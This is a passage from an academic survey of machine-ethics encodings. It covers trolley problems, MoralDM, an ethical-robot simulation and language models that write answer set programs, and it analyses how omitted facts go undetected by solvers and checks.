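| Slippery, running unknown | 0.29, not guilty | 0.45, not guilty |
| Not slippery, running unknown | 0.79, no verdict | 0.97, guilty |
| Not running, not slippery | 0.97, guilty | 0.97, guilty |
| Both unknown | 0.597 (by hand), not guilty | 0.97, guilty |

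The printed probabilities give 0.80 in the third row, which does not affect the verdict. The closed-world version returns a guilty verdict for Ian when the jury has no evidence about either question. Han and colleagues' program avoids this by averaging over what the jury does not know. But the program allows only two explanations, that Ian shoved the man on purpose or by accident. It still treats its lists of causes and individuals as complete, so it cannot represent the possibility that the man jumped or that a third person pushed him.

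*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) extends probabilistic reasoning to plans with several steps and to more than one moral theory. Its test case is whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. The paper uses a Markov decision process, which requires a list of each action's possible results and their probabilities. The planner relies on the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's procedure of hypothetical retrospection, which assesses a decision by how it would look in hindsight from each possible outcome.

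### A robot that simulates what will happen

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, replaced logical effect rules with a simulation. They used two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres and designated one of two locations in it as dangerous. A red robot stood in for a human, and a blue one had an "ethical layer" that checked its options about once a second. Overhead cameras tracked both robots.

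The blue robot uses the red robot's gaze to guess where the red robot is heading. It then considers going to either location or to one of three points on the red robot's predicted path. For each destination it can reach in time, it simulates both robots moving in straight lines and stopping if they come within half a metre of each other. It scores each result by how far each robot ends up from the danger and whether the blue robot has obeyed any spoken order.

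Vanderelst and Winfield wanted the robot to follow Asimov's laws, with human safety first. They ran four experiments with the same code, and show five trials of each:

| Red robot ("human") | Order to the blue robot | What the blue robot did |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | none, but its initial goal is the dangerous location | went to the safe location instead |
| Stands still | go to the dangerous location | obeyed |
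| Walks towards the danger | none | stopped the red robot by getting in its way |
| Walks towards the danger | go to the safe location | stopped the red robot, then obeyed |

The robot in this system works out from positions and speeds whether standing at a particular point will save the human, so it can handle starting positions for which nobody has written an effect rule. This relaxes the assumption that the programmer has listed the effects of each action.

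But the researchers wrote the simulator's physics, including the assumption that a human stops when a robot comes close. That was true of the red robot because it ran collision avoidance with the same half-metre limit, but a real person might walk around the robot. The list of options was also fixed. The red robot could give spoken orders, but the blue robot's options did not include shouting a warning. The blue robot also did not have to recognise the danger. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes an earlier experiment with different robots, in which the danger was a virtual hole that the researchers told the robot about.

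The scoring formula can also make the robot break the first law. If the human's predicted safety is above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score depends on obedience and the robot's own safety. Otherwise, the score equals the human's safety. Calculated by hand, an option that disobeys an order but makes the human completely safe scores at most 0.25, while one that obeys and leaves the human's safety at 0.7 scores 0.7, so the robot would obey. This did not happen in the experiments because the red robot was heading straight for the danger, where its predicted safety was only about 0.08.

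### Causes when an action can turn out in several ways

A program that judges an action afterwards may need to establish whether the action caused a harm, even though the action could have turned out differently. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, 2025) divides each event into the agent's action and the environment's reaction. In its example, a robot passes through two risky locations and may become vulnerable at either. An observer later finds that the robot is vulnerable but does not know which location made it vulnerable.

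An action *certainly causes* a result if it is a cause in every possible history that ends with that result, and *possibly causes* it if it is a cause in at least one such history. Moving to the first risky location certainly caused the vulnerability, because the robot either became vulnerable there or had to pass through it to reach the second. Moving to the second location only possibly caused it.

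Rostamigiv and others introduced these two definitions in a 2024 paper, but reasoned about them by going through every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of uncertain actions. Khan and colleagues build on that work in their 2025 paper, but avoid listing the histories by working backwards from the last action. In 2024, Beckers extended equation-based causal models to uncertain outcomes, but Khan and colleagues say it is unclear how those models could express the order of events or facts that do not persist.

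In a trolley encoding, throwing the switch could have two reactions, in which the trolley turns or the switch jams. If the person on the side track dies, throwing the switch certainly caused the death, because the switch worked in every history that includes the death, even though the action was not certain to kill. For decisions made in advance, the logic has separate operators for what holds after at least one outcome and what holds after all of them. A programmer would have to decide whether a merely possible harm counts under the doctrine of double effect.

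The loop case raises a similar question about means. Han and colleagues imagine that the man on the loop might notice the trolley and get away. They argue that the agent still intends to use him, since throwing the switch makes sense only in the hope that the trolley will hit him. A means test can give the same answer if it is applied only to the histories in which the five are rescued, since all of these include the collision. Khan and colleagues already restrict histories to those with the observed result, but their definitions would need adapting. The definitions treat the agent's actions as causes, not events such as collisions, and they require the result to be false at the start, whereas the five are alive from the beginning. The programmer would need a new fluent, such as `out_of_danger(five)`, that becomes true during the story.

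Liu and Belle (2025) define cause more simply in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*. They remove actions from the start of a known history, along with any later actions this makes impossible, and check whether the result still follows. Each action in their logic has only one outcome, so modeling a switch that sometimes jams would require extending the logic.

Khan and colleagues' approach allows an action to have more than one possible outcome, but the programmer still lists the possible reactions. If the list for the switch contains turning and jamming but not derailment, no history in the encoding includes a passenger's death in a derailment, so the definitions of cause do not apply to that death.

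## 2008 to 2026: producing the encoding from text

In most of the systems described so far, whoever wrote the encoding already knew which verdict the program was supposed to return. One way to reduce the influence of that knowledge is to have software produce the encoding from a written story. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) tried this in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* with MoralDM, a program that models how people decide moral dilemmas. They wanted to reduce tailorability, their term for the possibility that researchers choose a representation because it makes a particular example work rather than because it follows a uniform convention.

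### From simplified English to a decision

MoralDM's inputs are stories that psychologists had used in experiments. In one, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Diverting the convoy to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to divert it.

A researcher first rewrites the story in simplified English, because software of the time could not handle unrestricted text. The program then works in four steps:

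1. A language system called EA NLU translates the sentences into logic. It identifies events such as ordering, saving and dying, and infers that "you" must choose between giving the order and doing nothing.
2. Fixed rules look for sacred values, which people refuse to trade off against anything else. Causing someone's death violates one.
3. The program adds up the consequences of each option, which gives 1,000 − 100 = 900 for the order and −900 for doing nothing. It then classes the two totals as close or far apart, and a sacred value makes it more willing to class them as close.
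4. Two modules choose an option. One applies moral rules. If a sacred value is at stake and the totals are close, it picks the option that does not violate the value, and otherwise it picks the higher total. The other module copies the decision from similar cases that the program has already solved. If they disagree, the moral rules win, and if only one has an answer, the program uses that.

Dehghani and colleagues report that the program classes 900 and −900 as close and lets the convoy continue to the first camp, but the printed formulas would divert it. Under those formulas, two totals A and B are close if |A − B| ≤ *k* × max(|A|, |B|), where *k* is at most 1. Here the left side is 1,800 and the right side is at most 900, so no sacred value can make the totals close, and the code must have compared them in some other way.

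Translating from text makes it harder to tailor the encoding. Several projects used EA NLU, which took most of its vocabulary from ResearchCyc, a general knowledge base of everyday objects and events. A researcher who wanted a label like ACORDA's `i_kill` would have had to introduce it through the wording of the English input.

But the researcher still writes the simplified English. The last sentence of the convoy story states that the order will cause 100 people to die in the first camp. Without that sentence, nothing in the encoding would link the order to any deaths, because the program does not infer that people starve when their food goes elsewhere. The simplified version also omits the original's remark that airplanes cannot be used. The psychologists included the remark to stop participants from thinking of an airlift, but MoralDM's encoding has no airplanes, so an airlift is already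 impossible.

### What MoralDM's results measure

In a first experiment, MoralDM's choices matched the participants' on all eight stories, which Dehghani and colleagues report as significant at *p* < 0.005. That figure is consistent with a comparison to eight coin tosses (1/2⁸ is about 0.004). However, in all eight stories people prefer the option with the lower total utility, so a program that always picked that option would also have scored eight out of eight.

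The second experiment used all 12 stories from one psychological study, and MoralDM matched people's choices on 11. EA NLU could translate only four of the stories. The researchers encoded the other eight by hand, so those eight had no protection against tailoring.

This experiment also shows one way to cope with missing knowledge. The moral rules gave no answer for four stories. In one, about Israeli settlements, the program had no rule that land could be a sacred value. For three of the four, the program reached the right decision by comparing the story with solved cases, such as one about a nature preserve. A precedent can therefore fill an unnoticed gap in the rules if the old case resembles the new one in the ways that matter. In a third experiment, adding solved cases produced more correct answers and fewer blanks. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but the change was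 not significant. Blass and Forbus, in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, later objected that comparing each story with every stored case is computationally intractable.

The stories closest to the trolley cases are in a companion paper on MoralDM (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008). In one, a bomb is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant. Someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest, or throw one guest onto the bomb. People preferred throwing the bomb, as they prefer flipping the switch to pushing someone off the footbridge. MoralDM separates the two options by checking whether the action affects the source of the harm or a potential victim, which is a rough substitute for testing whether the victim is used as a means. EA NLU translated all four stories of this kind, and MoralDM's choices matched people's in each. The translation was still only partly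 automatic, because the experimenters chose among the readings EA NLU offered when a sentence was ambiguous.

### Language models that write and repair programs

A language model can read the original story, so nobody has to rewrite it first. Early attempts asked the model for a complete logic program in a single step, and the results were poor. In one test, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote flawed programs for 17 of 21 graph problems. Newer systems work in a loop. The model writes some rules, runs a solver, uses the error message or unexpected answer to revise the rules, and runs the solver again.

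*ASP-Bench* (Szeider 2026) tested such a loop on 64 problems, including logic puzzles, scheduling and planning, each in an easy and a hard version. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a written guide to answer set programming. It solved all 128 versions in every run, with two runs for each easy version and three for each hard one. The hard versions took 7.7 code executions on average, from 3.7 for the easiest to 26 for a problem about assembling DNA sequences. Besides correcting syntax, the agent could test its rules on a smaller problem. In one run on a variant of the Tower of Hanoi, its program was too slow with four disks, so it tried one to three disks before returning to the full problem.

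Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also helped to write the problems, and Szeider had refined the guide on a few of the easy ones, so the test was not entirely independent of the agent. More importantly, these problems state their constraints, unlike moral dilemmas. A trolley story relies on readers to know that trolleys can't steer, that heavy objects stop them and that being hit by a trolley is usually fatal.

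Szeider scored the agent with hidden scripts that check whether its solution satisfies the problem. This is fairer than comparing its program with a reference program, since many different programs can be correct. But a correct solution does not show that the rules are complete. In one of the easy problems, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie:

- Alice says that Bob is a knave.
- Bob says that Alice and Charlie are of the same type.
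- Charlie says that Alice is a knight.

The program for this puzzle has eight constraints, two of which ensure that Bob's statement is true if Bob is a knight. Working through the other six by hand still gives only the correct answer, in which Bob is a knight and the others are knaves, so the script would accept the program without those two constraints. The omission would show up only in a puzzle where the speakers make different statements.

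### Rules from a model, facts from a dataset

Testing one set of rules on many cases makes such gaps easier to find. Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, asked nine models to write rules that answer questions about images and short videos. Each model started with an empty file and had 100 training examples, a solver and one hour. The researchers then scored the rules on 200 examples that the model had not seen, and ran each condition three times. The table gives average accuracy for the four strongest models and for rules written by people:

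| Author of the rules | Simple shapes (CLEVR) | Photographs (GQA) | Collision videos (CLEVRER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 41.8% | 86.7% |
| People | 100% | 77.5% | none available |

Three of the models beat the handwritten rules on photographs. Repeated repair with the solver loop doesn't always help. GPT-5 did worse on photographs with the loop than when it wrote the rules in one attempt, which gave 50.2%.

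The datasets supplied the objects, their properties and the steps of each question as logical facts, so the models did not have to interpret pictures and wrote only the rules that operate on those facts. The high scores show that current models can write a large, working set of rules, but not that they can decide which facts belong in the encoding.

Higuera Ruiz and colleagues also separated wrong answers from cases where the rules gave no answer. GPT-5's rules gave no answer on 13.5% of test examples, compared with less than 1% for the other three models in the table. This is the closest measurement in these studies to a count of omissions, because many of these failures occurred where the model had written no rule for that kind of question.

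In a moral encoding, however, an omission rarely leaves the program without an answer. Inertia and negation as failure fill the gap. The handwritten rules for photographs contain an example, simplified here:

```
answer(yes) :- asks(frisbee, yellow), colour(frisbee, yellow).
answer(no)  :- asks(frisbee, yellow), not answer(yes).
```

If the dataset omits the frisbee's colour, the program answers that the frisbee is not yellow. Higuera Ruiz and colleagues would count that as wrong, and could because the dataset includes the correct answer to the question. For a trolley story, a programmer usually has only a survey verdict to compare the program's answer with, so the circularity objection applies again.

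### Ethical rules for a world the user describes

MoralDM's designers wrote the moral rules and used software to describe the situation. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) reverses this division of work. The user uploads a description of a planning problem, including the available actions with their preconditions and effects, and names principles such as beneficence or privacy. A language model then drafts ethical rules for that problem and explains each one. The user edits the rules and rates the importance of their ethical features from 1 to 5. The model turns the result into code, which the user reviews before a planner searches for the plan with the lowest total penalty, including penalties for ethical violations. The system shows this plan next to one made without the ethical rules.

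Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which the method, using a DeepSeek model, generated the code with a success rate of 82.2%. They describe the results as promising but not exceptional, and they do not define success. The rate covers only the step from a rule to code, so even 100% would not show that the user's description of the world is complete.

One example is a self-driving car that might take an unauthorised shortcut to get a sick passenger to hospital. Suppose the shortcut crosses a playground, but the uploaded file lists only the time it saves. The model may draft a sensible rule against endangering pedestrians, but the file doesn't describe any action as endangering them, so the planner takes the shortcut without an ethical penalty. The user can review every rule and every line of code without finding the mistake, because it is an omission from the file that the user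 supplied.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the system infer the relevant facts from its own observations while an overseer supplies the moral reasons. In the paper's example, a patient tells an AI therapist about a plan for self-harm. The therapist has rules about privacy and about respecting patients' wishes, but none about foreseeable harm, so it keeps the patient's location private and does not intervene. The overseer then adds the missing rule. An overseer can correct an omission this way only after the system has acted without the rule and someone has noticed.

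### Dilemmas from four novels

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a language model produce the facts and the duties together. They needed dilemmas for training a smaller model to argue about ethics, and wanted each one to force a choice. The larger model, Gemma-4 31B, went through *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* in chunks and extracted 185 dilemmas. For each, it wrote a premise and two duties in a form that the solver Z3 can check. A dilemma passes if it meets three criteria:

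1. The premise and the first duty can be true together.
2. The premise and the second duty can be true together.
3. The premise and both duties cannot all be true together.

Of the 185 dilemmas, 156 passed. The instructions to the model include a worked example about a man who steals bread for his sister's starving child. Written as rules, it reads:

```
premise:   child_starving.   neg legal_means.   bread_stolen.
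duty 1:    bread_stolen :- child_starving.
duty 2:    neg bread_stolen.
```

The example fails the second criterion when checked by hand. The premise records the theft, so the man has no way to obey the law. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues describe the same fault in a separate batch of 130 dilemmas that a model invented without using a novel. In eight of those, one duty was impossible to fulfil, mostly because the premise included a fact that contradicted the duty. The solver check is good at catching this kind of error.

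Removing `bread_stolen` from the premise fixes the example, which then passes all three criteria. A check by hand shows that it still passes if `neg legal_means` is changed to `legal_means`, even though the man could then buy the bread and would face no dilemma. The first duty should have been to feed the child. Encoding it as a duty to steal left out every other way of getting food.

The instructions encourage such encodings by calling for mutually exclusive duties where possible and suggesting that one duty assert a statement and the other its negation. Two such duties conflict whatever the premise contains, so the third criterion holds automatically. Z3 also makes no closed-world assumption, so leaving a fact out of the premise can only make the first two criteria easier to meet. A missing fact therefore can't make an encoding with directly contradictory duties fail.

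De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues acknowledge that Z3 checks the encoding and not the story. They also point out that the encoding can't express that one duty outweighs another, and suggest weighted constraints to fix this. Training on the dilemmas made the smaller model more consistent. On ambiguous cases, reordering the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at choosing the right moral for a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

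### Adding premises until the verdict follows

A theorem prover can show that a verdict follows from the encoding, as well as check that the encoding is consistent. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) starts with premises, a moral or factual conclusion, and an explanation meant to connect them. A language model translates all three into logic. The system checks that the premises and explanation do not contradict each other, and a prover then tries to derive the conclusion. If the prover fails, the language model revises the explanation to fill the gap, for up to three rounds. The best combination of language model and logic produced a valid explanation in 78% of 103 cases.

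In one case, a patient with a high fever is severely confused and refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The conclusion to prove is that you ought to give the treatment. When the first proof failed, the model added a premise very close to that conclusion. The premise was, in effect, that you ought to treat if the life-saving benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treating no longer applies.

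This procedure is a legitimate way to find out what an argument needs to be valid, which is Farjami and colleagues' aim. If it were used to produce moral encodings, it would automate the tailoring that MoralDM's designers tried to prevent, because the model chooses premises to reach a verdict fixed in advance. Given the opposite verdict, the model could look for premises that support it, and the consistency check would reject them only if they contradicted something already in the encoding. Farjami and colleagues say they did not evaluate whether the added premises were the ones a person would find most natural.

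### A minibus on the side track

The limits of all these checks are easiest to see in a trolley story. Suppose that five people are on the main track and a workman is on the side track. A later paragraph mentions a minibus with six children, stalled on the side track close behind the workman, where a diverted trolley would hit it too. A model translates the story but misses the minibus:

```
premise:   dies(five) :- neg throw.     dies(workman) :- throw.
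duty 1:    neg dies(five).
duty 2:    neg dies(workman).
```

Checked by hand, this encoding passes the three criteria used for the novels. Throwing the switch fulfils the first duty, waiting fulfils the second, and no action fulfils both. Adding `dies(children) :- throw` makes the encoding true to the story, and it still passes in the same way, but the right action may change. Without the minibus, throwing the switch kills one person to save five, which meets double effect's condition of proportion, but with the minibus it kills seven to save five.

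Other checks do no better unless they use information from outside the encoding:

| Check | What a pass establishes | The encoding without the minibus |
|---|---|---|
| A solver runs the program | The rules are well formed | passes |
| The program has an answer set | The rules and constraints do not contradict one another | passes |
| Z3 tests the two duties | Each duty can be fulfilled, but not both | passes |
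| A prover derives the verdict | The verdict follows from the encoded facts and principle | passes |
| A separate script checks the answer | The answer fits the facts that the script's author listed | fails only if the author noticed the minibus |

Researchers could measure omissions directly by inserting one sentence into a story to add a victim, an effect or a precondition, then having the model translate both versions. They would count how often the second encoding contains the new fact and connects it to the right action. This would apply McCarthy's test of elaboration tolerance to the translator, with the extra sentence in English instead of logic.
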